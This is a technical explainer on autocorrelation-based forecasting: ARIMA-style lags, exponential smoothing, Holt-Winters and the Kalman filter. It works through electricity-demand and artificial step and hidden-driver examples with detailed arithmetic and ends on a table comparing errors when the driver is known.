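# Forecasting from a series' own past: ARIMA, Holt-Winters, Kalman filters, RNNs and LSTMs when outside causes drive the series

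## What autocorrelation is and how outside causes produce it

A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity in order of time, usually at equal intervals, such as a country's daily electricity use or the hourly height of a river. In most time series, neighbouring values resemble each other, and statisticians call this resemblance autocorrelation. Many forecasting methods depend on it. Exponential smoothing, the Kalman filter, ARIMA models and recurrent neural networks work very differently, but in their basic forms they all predict later values of a series from earlier ones, without requiring an account of why the series changes.

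### Electricity demand and temperature

Outside causes usually move a series, and weather is a large one for daily electricity demand. Jayanetti and Kalia (2026), in *Marginal Structural Models for Electricity Demand under Treatment-Confounder Feedback*, studied Ontario over 2018 and 2019 and found a U-shaped response to temperature. Demand was lowest at a daily mean of 8.1 °C and rose on both sides, from heating in the cold and cooling in the heat. Their analysis suggests that demand rises by about 9.8 MW for each squared degree of distance from that minimum, so a day 20 degrees colder than the minimum adds about 3,900 MW. They related demand to the previous day's temperature because buildings hold heat and respond late.

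The British grid operator allows for the same delay with an "effective temperature". Each day's figure is half the previous day's figure plus half the average temperature of the last four hours. *Assessing the Shortfall Risk of GB Electricity Grid* (Bhattacharya, Dent and colleagues, 2026) models daily winter peak demand from 2009 to 2020 using effective temperature, wind, season and day of the week. Each one-degree fall in effective temperature went with about 562 MW of extra demand.

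Those two facts are enough to work through an example. Suppose the weather turns 10 °C colder overnight and stays cold, nothing else changes, and a forecaster uses yesterday's demand as today's forecast.

| Day of the cold spell | Fall in effective temperature (°C) | Extra demand (MW) | Error from repeating yesterday's demand (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2,810 | 2,810 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 4,220 | 1,410 |
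| 3 | 8.75 | 4,920 | 700 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 5,270 | 350 |

By the fourth day, yesterday's demand is a decent substitute for a temperature reading. It is no help on the first day, when the grid operator probably needs the forecast most. A forecaster therefore needs to know when yesterday's value can stand in for the cause and when it will mislead.

A series' own past can stand in very well for the outside causes that drive it. In the heating data of *A Deep Learning Framework for Heat Demand Forecasting* (2026), demand has a rank correlation of about 0.97 with its own value 24 hours earlier and about −0.91 with air temperature. The earlier value is more closely associated with demand, even though temperature is the cause and yesterday's consumption mostly is not. One likely reason is that yesterday's consumption reflects the temperature together with everything else that has not changed since,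 such as the number of buildings on the network and the habits of the people in them. The comparison somewhat overstates how useful the earlier value is, because over four years of data much of either correlation comes from the difference between winter and summer, which can be predicted without a model.

### Measuring dependence on the past

Write y(t) for the value of a series at step t. A lag is an earlier value, such as y(t−1), or the number of steps back to it. The autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between the series and itself k steps earlier. For T observations with mean m, the textbook section *Autocorrelation* gives the estimate as

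r(k) = Σ (y(t) − m)(y(t−k) − m) / Σ (y(t) − m)²

where the sum on top runs from t = k+1 to T and the sum below runs over all T values.

The course page *Exploration of Autocorrelation Concepts* gives this ten-number series: 4.4, 4.2, 4.2, 4.0, 4.4, 4.7, 4.9, 5.3, 5.4, 5.5. The mean is 4.7, and the squared deviations from it add up to 2.70. Multiplying each deviation by the one before it gives nine products that add up to 2.06, so the autocorrelation at lag 1 is r(1) = 2.06/2.70 = 0.763. The eight products of deviations two steps apart add up to 1.21, so r(2) = 1.21/2.70 = 0.448.

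Some of that 0.448 is second-hand. If each value resembles the one before, then values two steps apart will resemble each other even with no direct link between them. The partial autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation left between y(t) and y(t−k) after removing whatever the values in between account for. At lag 1 nothing lies in between, and it equals r(1). At lag 2 it is

p(2) = (r(2) − r(1)²) / (1 − r(1)²)

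which comes to −0.32 for the ten numbers. (With so few observations a figure of that size could easily be chance.) The partial autocorrelation at lag k is also, almost exactly, the coefficient on the k-th lag when one regresses the series on its last k values.

A real series can look different in its autocorrelations and its partial autocorrelations. Neupane (2026), in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*, plotted both for three homes in Erbil, Iraq. In two of them, the autocorrelation of daily use stayed near 0.5 for two weeks and was still about 0.25 after 60 days, but the first three partial autocorrelations accounted for most of the direct dependence. Use in these homes jumped from day to day around a slowly drifting level. In the third home, which used the least electricity, the autocorrelation never rose much above 0.3.

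All of this assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its mean and variance stay the same over time and the correlation between two values depends only on how far apart in time they are. If the series isn't stationary, a single mean m has no clear meaning, and a correlation from last year's data may not hold next year. The ten numbers above climb steadily from the fourth onward, so they are probably not stationary.

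A driver is an outside cause that affects the series but is not affected by it. Temperature is a driver of electricity demand, but the wholesale price of electricity is not, because high demand also pushes up the price. A covariate is any variable other than the series itself that a forecaster feeds to a model, whether or not it is a cause. A known-future covariate has values that are available in advance for the whole forecast period, such as a planned price or the date of Christmas, when British electricity demand drops for two weeks. A past-only covariate, such as measured temperature, has known values only up to the moment of forecasting. A forecaster who wants tomorrow's temperature has to use a weather forecast, which has its own errors.

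Covariates also need reliable records. Neupane found that on 68 percent of dates in the Erbil data, at least one temperature figure recurred exactly on two or more other dates, which suggests that someone had filled gaps by copying one year's weather into others. A forecaster who uses only the meter's past readings avoids this problem.

Jayanetti and Kalia distinguish forecasting models, which predict demand under the conditions that occur, from causal models, which describe how demand would change if someone set those conditions to chosen values. A lag can work well in a forecasting model and still be useless in a causal one.

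The horizon is the number of steps ahead that a forecast looks. The simplest forecast, called persistence, predicts that the next value will equal the last one, and forecasters use it as the baseline that any serious method should beat. Two common measures of forecast error are the mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors, and the mean squared error, which averages their squares, so that one error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1. On the last nine of the ten numbers, persistence has a mean absolute error of 0.21 and a mean squared error of 0.061. Predicting the overall mean of 4.7 every time gives 0.48 and 0.29 for the same nine values. A skill score is the percentage by which a forecast's error is lower than the baseline's. With the mean as the baseline, persistence has a skill score of 56 percent on absolute error.

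For a stationary series there is an exact link between autocorrelation and the success of persistence. If the variance is v and the autocorrelation at lag h is ρ(h), then

average of (y(t) − y(t−h))² = 2v(1 − ρ(h))

while predicting the mean costs v. Persistence therefore wins, on squared error, only when the autocorrelation at that horizon exceeds one half. In the two steadier Erbil homes it sits right at that border. Yesterday's reading alone is about as good a guide there as the long-run average, and a forecaster would do better with some blend of the two.

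### Yule's pendulum

By the 1920s astronomers had long known that the yearly number of sunspots rises and falls about every eleven years, but not quite regularly. The British statistician George Udny Yule thought the irregularity might belong to the motion itself, whereas the usual approach was to look for a strict cycle hidden by measurement errors. In *On a Method of Investigating Periodicities in Disturbed Series*, Yule (1927) asked the reader to picture a swinging pendulum with an automatic recorder, left alone in a room. Boys then get in and pelt it with peas, sometimes from one side and sometimes from the other.

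A pea that hits the pendulum changes its swing and therefore every later reading, whereas a measurement error affects only one reading. The graph stays surprisingly smooth, but the height and timing of the waves vary. An undisturbed pendulum observed at equal steps obeys u(t) = c·u(t−1) − u(t−2), where the constant c depends on the period, and the peas add a random term ε(t) at each step. Yule simulated this with four dice for a pendulum whose undisturbed period was exactly ten steps. Measured from trough to trough, single waves lasted from 8.6 to 11.3 steps.

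Yule then regressed the sunspot numbers for 1749 to 1924 on their own two previous values:

u(t) = 13.85 + 1.343·u(t−1) − 0.655·u(t−2) + ε(t)

The coefficients follow from two autocorrelations, r(1) = 0.811 and r(2) = 0.434. The coefficient on the first lag is r(1)(1 − r(2))/(1 − r(1)²) = 1.343, and the coefficient on the second is p(2), which the formula above gives as −0.655. Two lags left 19.5 percent of the variance unexplained and five lags left 19.3 percent, and Yule judged it "an entire waste of time" to go beyond two. By the identity above, persistence would leave about 38 percent unexplained at one year ahead and would do worse than forecasting the mean at two years.

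By itself, this equation describes an oscillation that shrinks to about a tenth of its size within one period of 10.6 years, but the sunspot cycle shows no sign of dying out. On Yule's account, disturbances keep the cycle going, and the lags describe only how the system passes each disturbance on. The regression therefore responds well to a shock that is already in the data but can't predict the next one. The sunspot number was 7.0 in 1775 and 19.8 in 1776, from which the equation gives 36 for 1777. The actual number was 92.5. Using that number, the equation gives 125 for 1778, when the actual number was 154.4.

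Yule did not think the equation fully explained the sunspot numbers. The disturbances showed two patterns that random ones would not. They tended to be positive while sunspot numbers were rising and negative while the numbers were falling, and periods of about forty years with large disturbances alternated with quieter periods.

The pendulum's next position depends physically on its earlier ones. Yule's closing remarks state the general condition, that outside circumstances affect a variable whose value is also "a function of the immediately preceding values". But the regression cannot establish that this holds for the sun. The course notes *lynx acf example* fit the same kind of equation to a series of lynx numbers and get coefficients of 1.384 and −0.748, fairly close to those for sunspots. Lynx numbers depend on earlier numbers because lynx reproduce, but the similar coefficients don't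 show that sunspots have a similar mechanism.

### Slutzky's moving sums

In the same year, 1927, Eugen Slutsky, a statistician in Moscow, published a paper in Russian showing that a mechanism could produce waves without using past values of the series. A revised English version, *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, followed as Slutzky (1937), using the other common spelling of his name. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *The Meaning of Slutsky*, economists in Europe and the United States had barely heard of him when the original appeared.

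The argument starts from a crop, whose size depends on many days of rain and not on one. Let each value of a series be the sum of the last n random causes:

y(t) = x(t) + x(t−1) + … + x(t−n+1)

Each value y is the sum of n consecutive causes x, which are independent of each other and equally variable. Neighbouring sums share n−1 causes, so their correlation is (n−1)/n. More generally, sums k steps apart share n−k causes and have a correlation of (n−k)/n, until at n steps and beyond they share none and the correlation is zero. With n = 10, the autocorrelations are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on, reaching zero at lag 10. The y values are correlated because they share causes, even though no y affects any other.

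Slutzky used the last digits of the numbers drawn in a Soviet government lottery loan as random causes. A stretch of their ten-term sums looks remarkably like an index of English business cycles for 1855 to 1877. Taking ten-term sums of these sums gave smoother waves. The lengths of the half-waves varied about as much, relative to their average, as the lengths of 93 business cycles from twelve other countries (48.6 percent against 47.0 percent).

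The Minneapolis Fed's essay calls the artificial waves "indistinguishable from business cycles", which seems too strong. Their match with the English index was judged by eye, over a chosen stretch and with separate scales, and Yule had shown in 1926 how easily unrelated series can appear to move together. The experiment does show that summing purely random values can produce cycles and high autocorrelations, but it doesn't establish whether economies work that way.

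The change from one ten-term sum to the next equals the digit that enters minus the digit that drops out, so two successive changes have no digit in common and their correlation is zero. A forecaster can predict the next level of such a series quite well from its last value, but can't use the last change to predict the next one.

British effective temperature is a Slutzky sum with unequal weights: half of today's temperature, a quarter of yesterday's, an eighth of the day before's, and so on. Even if daily temperatures were unrelated to each other, effective temperature would have autocorrelations of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and onward, and so would demand. Real temperatures persist from day to day, which raises these figures. Demand is also autocorrelated for reasons other than temperature. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that the part of demand their regression leaves unexplained is positively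 autocorrelated, so a day of unusually high demand for its weather tends to precede another. Their regression is missing some persistent cause, and including yesterday's demand would capture some of its effect without anyone having to identify it.

### Two examples for comparing methods

Two artificial series make it possible to compare forecasting methods on equal terms.

In the step example, a noise-free series stays at 100 until a driver, such as a new factory, raises it permanently to 110. Forecasters call such a sudden, lasting change in the average a level shift. Persistence misses by 10 once and is exact from then on. Every method that uses only lags must miss the first step, since every earlier value is 100, but methods differ a good deal in how long they take to recover. With a known-future covariate, such as an announced opening date, a forecaster could avoid even the first miss,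 provided they had some basis for estimating the effect at 10. If no factory has opened before, the series' history can't provide that estimate.

The step also produces autocorrelation. Ten values at 100 followed by ten at 110 have r(1) = 0.85, r(2) = 0.70 and r(3) = 0.55. The values don't vary within either level, so all of this autocorrelation comes from the single outside event that moved the series from 100 to 110.

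The hidden-driver example has noise and no jumps:

y(t) = x(t) + e(t), with x(t) = 0.8·x(t−1) + u(t)

Here x is the driver, which the forecaster does not observe, and u and e are independent random shocks with variances 0.36 and 0.25. The variance of x satisfies var x = 0.64·var x + 0.36, so it is 1, and the variance of y is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Values of x k steps apart have covariance 0.8^k. The noise e adds to the variance of y but not to this covariance, so the autocorrelation of y at lag k is 0.8^k/1.25, or 0.64, 0.512, 0.41 and 0.33 at the first four lags.

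The partial autocorrelations of y are 0.64, 0.17 and 0.05 at the first three lags. The driver x depends on only one step of its past, but the second lag of y is still useful because y(t−1) is a noisy reading of x(t−1), and an older reading helps average out the noise. A method can do this averaging by keeping a state, which is a few numbers that summarize the past and that the method updates at each step.

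Predicting the long-run mean gives a mean squared error of 1.25, and persistence gives 0.90. Knowing yesterday's x exactly would reduce the error to 0.61, and no method that has only past values of y can do better than that. Knowing today's x would leave only the noise, 0.25. Past values of y also become less useful at longer horizons. Persistence beats the mean at one and two steps ahead but does worse from the third step on. If x is known in advance, the error stays at 0.25 at every horizon.

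Past values of y do not cause later ones in this series. Suppose y is electricity use and a utility pays its customers to use one unit less today. The best forecast of tomorrow's use from today's use alone, 0.64·y(t), falls by 0.64, but actual use tomorrow does not fall because the payment did not change x, the outside cause.

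## 1957 to 1960: Exponential smoothing and the Holt-Winters method

Exponential smoothing is one of the methods that need the least computation to forecast a series from its own past. Its simplest form keeps a single number, a running average that gives recent values more weight than old ones. Two Americans developed it independently, both through work for the US Navy. According to *Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005), Robert G. Brown began in 1944 with a model for tracking submarines. A mechanical device used the model to estimate a target's velocity and how far ahead of it to aim depth charges. In the early 1950s Brown adapted the idea to data that arrive at intervals, such as the demand for spare parts. The Navy adopted his method throughout its inventory systems because it needed less data storage than an ordinary moving average.

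Charles Holt worked on sales and later recalled a widespread need for a feasible way to forecast them product by product. Holt's 1957 report to the Office of Naval Research, reprinted in a journal in 2004 as *Forecasting seasonals and trends by exponentially weighted moving averages*, extended exponential smoothing to series with trends and seasons. In 1960, Holt's student Peter Winters tested these methods on real sales, and forecasters came to call them Holt-Winters.

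Winters (1960), in *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages*, explicitly left out causes. The method works on a sales history "taken out of context", with no information about the market, the economy, competing products, price changes or advertising. Winters left these out mostly because of cost. A company might need new forecasts every week or month for tens of thousands of products, and each application would need its own causal model.

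### A weighted average of all earlier values

Simple smoothing keeps a level l(t), which is an estimate of where the series currently stands. After each new value it updates the level by

l(t) = a·y(t) + (1 − a)·l(t−1)

where a is a weight between 0 and 1. The level is also the forecast for every later step. An equivalent way to write the rule is l(t) = l(t−1) + a·(y(t) − l(t−1)), so the forecast moves by a fraction a of each error.

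Replacing l(t−1) with its own formula, then l(t−2) with its own, and so on, gives

l(t) = a·y(t) + a(1−a)·y(t−1) + a(1−a)²·y(t−2) + …

The value k steps back has weight a(1−a)^k. With a = 0.3 the weights are 0.3, 0.21, 0.147, 0.103 and so on, and they add up to 1. Every past value contributes to the forecast, but a computer has to store only one number. With a = 1 the method is the same as persistence.

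In the step example, smoothing with a = 0.3 misses the first value at 110 by 10. The level then rises to 103, so the next error is 7, and each later error is 70 percent of the one before: 4.9, 3.4, 2.4, 1.7, 1.2 and, at the eighth observation, 0.8, the first below 1. The persistence baseline misses only once, so smoothing does worse than persistence on this noise-free series.

Forecasters smooth a series to reduce the effect of noise. If the series varies randomly around a constant level, the variance of the level estimate is the noise variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights, which is a/(2 − a). The table compares this factor with the speed of recovery.

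| Weight a | Observation at which the step error first falls below 1 | Share of noise variance passed on to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23rd | 5% |
| 0.3 | 8th | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5th | 33% |
| 0.7 | 3rd | 54% |
| 1 (persistence) | 2nd | 100% |

Raising the weight a speeds up recovery because more of each forecast error is counted as a lasting change, even when the error is only noise. Winters found this trade-off in seven years of monthly sales of a cooking utensil. With the weights for trend and season held fixed, the standard deviation of the forecast errors was 856 units at a = 0, fell to 487 at a = 0.2, and rose again to 825 at a = 1.

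### What simple smoothing assumes

In 1957 the economist Milton Friedman used an exponentially weighted sum of present and past incomes to estimate people's "permanent" income. John Muth then asked, as QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* puts it, which forecasting problem has this formula as its best answer. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, sets out the result that Muth published in 1960. The formula is optimal for a random walk with noise on top:

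y(t) = w(t) + e(t), with w(t) = w(t−1) + u(t)

This is the hidden-driver example with 0.8 replaced by 1. Each shock u changes the level for good, while each shock e lasts for one step. If q is the variance of u divided by the variance of e, the best weight satisfies a²/(1 − a) = q. Equal variances give a = 0.62, and a = 0.3 is right when the lasting shocks have about 13 percent of the variance of the passing ones. The same forecast is best at every horizon, because all that anyone can predict is the current w. (The Kalman filter, a tracking method also from 1960, settles into the same formula for this series.)

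In Muth's process, the change from one step to the next is u(t) + e(t) − e(t−1). Two successive changes contain the same e term with opposite signs, so their correlation is −1/(2 + q), which is −0.47 for a = 0.3. Changes further apart are uncorrelated.

Simple smoothing does not estimate autocorrelations from the data. Using it with a = 0.3 amounts to assuming that the changes have an autocorrelation of −0.47 at lag one and zero at longer lags. Choosing a to minimize past errors changes the lag-one value but leaves the others at zero. The step example fits this assumption badly because its one change is large and permanent, while the formula treats 70 percent of it as temporary noise.

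In the hidden-driver example the assumption is wrong in another way, because the driver drifts back towards its average. Smoothing still does fairly well one step ahead. With the best weight, about 0.55, its mean squared error is 0.78, against 0.90 for persistence and 1.25 for the long-run mean. But its forecast stays the same at every horizon while the driver's influence fades. By three steps ahead its error is 1.27, slightly worse than the long-run mean.

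Ledolter and Box (1976), in *Conditions for the Optimality of Exponential Smoothing Forecast Procedures*, complained that users of Brown's methods tacitly assumed that real series come from a narrow class. They could find no reason why such series should be especially common. They also disliked the automation, which they thought "discourages the use of the human mind". Their main example was the daily price of IBM shares. Brown had looked at the series and decided that quadratic curves suited short stretches of it. Smoothing based on those curves gave a mean squared error of 187 one day ahead, while a model close to persistence gave 92.

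The errors of Brown's version had an autocorrelation of 0.71 at lag 1, so yesterday's error could have predicted about half the variance of today's (0.71² = 0.50). That is roughly the whole gap between the two models. The example counts against the quadratic curves much more than against smoothing in general, because the better model, an ARIMA(0,1,1), gives the same forecasts as simple smoothing with the smoothing constant a close to 1.

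### Holt's trend

Simple smoothing lags behind a series that keeps rising. Holt added an estimate b(t) of the rise per step, with its own weight c:

l(t) = a·y(t) + (1 − a)·(l(t−1) + b(t−1))

b(t) = c·(l(t) − l(t−1)) + (1 − c)·b(t−1)

The forecast h steps ahead is l(t) + h·b(t). The table shows the results of both methods on the step example with a = 0.3 and c = 0.1, starting from a level of 100 and no trend. Each error is the actual value minus the forecast made one step earlier.

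| Observations at 110 | Error, simple | Error, Holt | Forecast 12 steps ahead, simple | Forecast 12 steps ahead, Holt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 103.0 | 106.6 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 105.1 | 111.3 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 106.6 | 114.6 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 107.6 | 116.7 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 108.3 | 118.0 |
| 6 | 1.7 | −0.1 | 108.8 | 118.7 |
| 7 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 109.2 | 118.9 |
| 8 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 109.4 | 118.8 |

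One step ahead, Holt's method at first looks better. After six observations its level is almost exactly right, but the level took six steps to climb there, and the second equation has turned that climb into a trend of 0.72 per step. Twelve steps of a trend that doesn't exist add 8.7 to the forecast. The one-step forecasts also overshoot, and their errors stay below 1 for good only from the nineteenth observation. (Anyone who repeats the calculation should check how their software defines c. In the form that Svetunkov (2023), in *Smooth forecasting with the smooth package in R*, uses, the trend moves by a fraction of the forecast error, and the equivalent setting is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.)

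Gardner and McKenzie addressed this in 1985 by shrinking the trend by a constant factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9, the forecast made after six observations for twelve steps ahead falls from 118.7 to 113.0. Gardner's review concludes that applying a damped trend to every series is "still difficult to beat". One plausible reason is that the causes of real trends often stop acting, and a damped forecast then has a smaller error.

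### Seasons as a substitute for causes

Winters's full method also keeps a seasonal term s for each period of the cycle, such as each month of the year. With m periods in a cycle and a third weight d, the additive version is

l(t) = a·(y(t) − s(t−m)) + (1 − a)·(l(t−1) + b(t−1))

s(t) = d·(y(t) − l(t)) + (1 − d)·s(t−m)

with the trend equation as before. The forecast h steps ahead, for h up to m, is l(t) + h·b(t) + s(t−m+h). In the multiplicative version, which Winters expected to suit most products, the seasonal term is a ratio. One divides by it where the additive version subtracts, calculates it from y(t)/l(t), and multiplies the rest of the forecast by it. This makes sense when the seasonal swing grows with sales, as when December sales are always double the average.

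Winters tested the multiplicative version on three series, forecasting one period ahead and using the first two or three years only to set starting values. The table gives the standard deviation of the errors. The last column gives the results with the same weights for all three series (0.2 for level, 0.4 for season and 0.1 for trend).

| Series | Average of the last two periods | Last year's average times a seasonal factor | Winters's method, best weights | Winters's method, common weights |
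|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking utensil | 733 | 512 | 479 | 494 |
| Paint | 177.9 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Cellars dug for new houses | 28.6 | 22.6 | 19.0 | 22.2 |

Most of the improvement over the crudest method comes from having seasonal factors at all. Compared with the second method, the common weights reduce the error by 4, 12 and 2 percent. Even those figures probably overstate the improvement, since Winters picked the weights by their results on the same data. Every method in the comparison used only past sales, so the test doesn't show whether information on prices or housebuilding would have helped. The forecasts certainly had room to improve, since even with the best weights the typical error was between 26 and 38 percent of average sales.

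A seasonal term represents the combined effect of causes that recur at regular intervals. The January term for electricity demand includes the usual effect of cold weather, short days and anything else typical of January, and nobody has to measure them separately. This can work well, as it did for the cellar series, where the best weights for season and trend were both zero, meaning that the seasonal pattern from the first three years needed no revision in the next four.

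The January term covers only a typical January, however. Suppose a forecaster uses the additive version, without a trend, for the monthly average of Britain's daily peak demand, and one January is 3 °C milder than normal. At about 562 MW per degree, demand is about 1,690 MW below the forecast. With a = 0.2 and d = 0.4, the method lowers the level by about 340 MW, which makes the February forecast too low if normal weather returns. It also lowers the January term by d(1 − a) times the error, or about 540 MW, which carries the mistake into the next January's forecast. Temperature data would have shown that neither the level nor the seasonal pattern had changed.

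The opposite problem arises when the seasonal pattern really changes, for example because households switch to electric heating. Winters noted that the method revises each seasonal factor only once per cycle. With d = 0.4 and a steady level, 22 percent of the old factor remains after three years.

Moving holidays cause avoidable errors. Easter fell on 5 April in 2026 and falls on 28 March in 2027. For a shop that sells more at Easter, a monthly method that had learned the 2026 pattern would forecast too little for March 2027 and too much for April. It would then revise the seasonal terms for both months towards the 2027 pattern, but Easter returns to April in 2028. The date of Easter is a known-future covariate, available centuries ahead, but these equations have no input for it.

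Causes that don't recur can also end up in the seasonal terms. Goodwin, in *The Holt-Winters Approach to Exponential Smoothing*, lists strikes, freak weather and sales promotions among the events that cause the method trouble. A promotion last May raises the May term, so this May's forecast is too high unless the company repeats the promotion. Winters saw a similar problem in a version without a trend equation, where short-lived rises from earlier years got into the seasonal factors and made later forecasts erratic.

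### Adding covariates

Forecasters have long corrected for planned events by hand. Gardner describes a recommendation by Williams and Miller (1999) to make the adjustment inside the forecast equation rather than adding it to the output. In the step example, suppose the forecaster knows that the factory will add 10. If they add 10 inside the equation, the forecast is 110, the error is zero and the level stays at 100. If they add 10 to the output instead, the method still computes an error of 10 and raises its level to 103. The next forecast is then 113 unless they cut the adjustment to 7.

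A more systematic approach came from rewriting smoothing as a statistical model. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* gives the simple case as two equations with the same random error ε(t): one for the observation, y(t) = l(t−1) + ε(t), and one for the state, l(t) = l(t−1) + a·ε(t). Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2008), in *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, devote a chapter to versions with covariates. In the simplest of these, the observation equation becomes

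y(t) = l(t−1) + p·x(t) + ε(t)

where x is the covariate and p a fixed coefficient. The level now tracks only what the covariate leaves unexplained. In the step example, the forecaster would have to find p outside the series.

Prices are easier to handle because most products have sold at several. *Demand forecasting in supply chain* (2019) adds price to a smoothing model in this way, with a coefficient that stays constant over time. A planned price cut can then raise the forecast before sales respond. Because the coefficient is constant, the model assigns the same effect to the same cut every time, even if customers stocked up during the last promotion.

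Svetunkov's software can select covariates and their lags from many candidates, and it can update the coefficients as well as the level after each forecast error. Updating the coefficients helps if customers become more sensitive to price over time. It also makes the model harder to estimate, because a single error is not enough to distinguish a change in a coefficient from a shift in the level.

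Svetunkov (2026), in *Augmented Dynamic Adaptive Model*, demonstrates the software on 150 sales figures and a leading indicator, a second series that tends to move before sales. Without the indicator, the automatically chosen smoothing model had a mean absolute error only 4 percent below that of persistence over the last 12 periods. Simple smoothing with three lags of the indicator had a skill score of 28 percent over the last 18 periods. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the test periods differ.

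The second score also depends on information a forecaster would not have had, because the test data included the indicator's recorded values for all of those 18 periods. When the software itself chose from lags and leads of up to seven periods, it kept lags three to seven. A forecaster using that model would have the indicator's recorded values for the first three steps ahead, but would also need to forecast the indicator from the fourth step on.

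## 1960: The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter uses a model of how a series arises to calculate how much weight to give the latest value, whereas in exponential smoothing the forecaster chooses that weight. Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born engineer, published the method in 1960 in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*. Engineers often need to know the position and speed of something they can measure only imperfectly. Stanley Schmidt of NASA's Ames Research Center soon saw that the filter could help navigate the Apollo spacecraft.

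The description consists of two equations. The transition equation gives the change in a hidden state from one step to the next, and the measurement equation relates the observed value to that state. The hidden-driver example already has this form:

x(t) = f·x(t−1) + u(t), with f = 0.8

y(t) = x(t) + e(t)

The state is the driver x, which the forecaster never sees. The forecaster has to supply f and the variances of u and e, either from knowledge of the system or by estimating them from past data.

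### Predict and update

The filter carries two numbers from step to step: an estimate z of the state, and P, the variance of the error in that estimate. Each cycle has two halves. Before the new observation arrives, the filter predicts (a raised minus marks a value from before the observation):

z⁻(t) = f·z(t−1)

P⁻(t) = f²·P(t−1) + var u

Here z⁻(t) is also the forecast of y(t), and the variance of the forecast error is P⁻(t) + var e. Once y(t) is known, the filter updates:

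K(t) = P⁻(t) / (P⁻(t) + var e)

z(t) = z⁻(t) + K(t)·(y(t) − z⁻(t))

P(t) = (1 − K(t))·P⁻(t)

The gain, K, is the fraction of the forecast error by which the estimate moves. Its formula comes from averaging two imperfect readings of the state, the prediction and the observation. With weight 1 − K on the prediction and K on the observation, the average has error variance (1 − K)²·P⁻ + K²·var e, which the K above minimizes. If the model is right and the random terms are normally distributed, no other use of the past values gives a smaller mean squared error.

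Two cycles of the hidden-driver example show the arithmetic. Before any data arrive, the best guess of the driver is its long-run mean of 0, with variance 1. Suppose the first two observations are 1.5 and 0.5.

| Step | Forecast of y | Variance of forecast error | Observed y | Gain K | New estimate z | New variance P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.738 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
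| 3 | 0.52 | 0.716 | | | | |

At the first step the gain is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the estimate moves from 0 to 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The forecast for the second step is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, because the driver tends to return to its mean. The second observation is 0.46 below that forecast, so the filter lowers its estimate by 66 percent of that difference.

The gain soon settles to a constant. Setting P⁻ equal to its own next value gives (P⁻)² − 0.27·P⁻ − 0.09 = 0, whose positive solution is 0.464. The steady variance of the forecast error is then 0.464 + 0.25 = 0.714, and the steady gain is 0.464/0.714 = 0.65. The third forecast, which uses only two observations, already has an error variance of 0.716, so the last two values contain almost all the useful information, as in Yule's sunspot equation.

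### How the model determines the weights on the lags

Written out in terms of past values, the steady filter's forecast for this series is

0.52·y(t) + 0.146·y(t−1) + 0.041·y(t−2) + …

Each weight is 0.28 times the one before. The weights add up to 0.72, and the remaining 0.28 goes to the long-run mean. In ARIMA terms, this is an ARMA(1,1) forecast. The weights in simple smoothing add up to 1, so it gives the long-run mean no weight. That accounts for the difference between its best mean squared error, 0.78, and the filter's 0.714.

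A different transition equation gives different weights from the same data. Set f = 1, so that the state is a random walk, and the update becomes z(t) = z(t−1) + K·(y(t) − z(t−1)), which is simple smoothing with a = K. In the steady state each update must remove exactly as much variance as each step adds, so K·P⁻ = var u. The definition of the gain rearranges to P⁻ = K·var e/(1 − K), and combining the two gives Muth's condition:

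K²/(1 − K) = var u / var e

A gain of 0.3 therefore needs a level variance of 0.129 times the noise variance.

The filter starts more sensibly than ordinary smoothing because it gives more weight to early observations, when little else is known about the level. If the forecaster knows nothing about the level beforehand, the first gain is 1, and the next ones for this variance ratio are 0.53, 0.40, 0.34 and 0.32, approaching 0.30. When an observation is missing, the filter skips the update, P grows, and the next observation gets a higher gain.

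### Entering a measured driver

Kalman's framework has a place for outside causes that smoothing originally lacked. In the general equations that *The Kalman Filter* (2016) sets out, the prediction of the state includes a control input, such as the thrust of a rocket engine. For a single state and a measured driver g(t), the transition equation becomes

x(t) = f·x(t−1) + p·g(t) + u(t)

and the prediction becomes z⁻(t) = f·z(t−1) + p·g(t). In the step example, let f = 1 and p = 10, and let g be 1 on the day the factory opens and 0 on all other days. The forecast rises to 110 on the right day and the error is zero.

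The British grid operator's effective temperature is a transition equation of this kind, with f = 0.5, p = 0.5, air temperature as the input and no random term. In the 10 °C cold spell example, a forecaster with a correct temperature forecast would avoid the first-day error of about 2,810 MW.

Most temperature forecasts contain some error, but the standard equations treat the input as known exactly, so they use it to predict the state but not the state's variance. If the forecast of tomorrow's temperature is typically wrong by 2 °C, effective temperature will be wrong by about 1 °C and demand by about 562 MW. To include this error in the stated uncertainty, the forecaster has to add p² times the variance of the input's error to var u.

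### What knowing the driver is worth

The hidden-driver example allows an exact comparison of three forecasters who know the true model. The first has only past values of y and uses the Kalman filter. The second also measures the driver x up to today, so its errors come only from the driver's future shocks and the measurement noise. The third also knows the driver's future values. The table gives their mean squared errors. Always predicting the mean gives a mean squared error of 1.25.

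| Steps ahead | Past values of y only | Driver measured up to today | Driver known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.610 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.907 | 0.840 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.030 | 0.988 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.160 | 1.143 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.240 | 1.238 | 0.25 |

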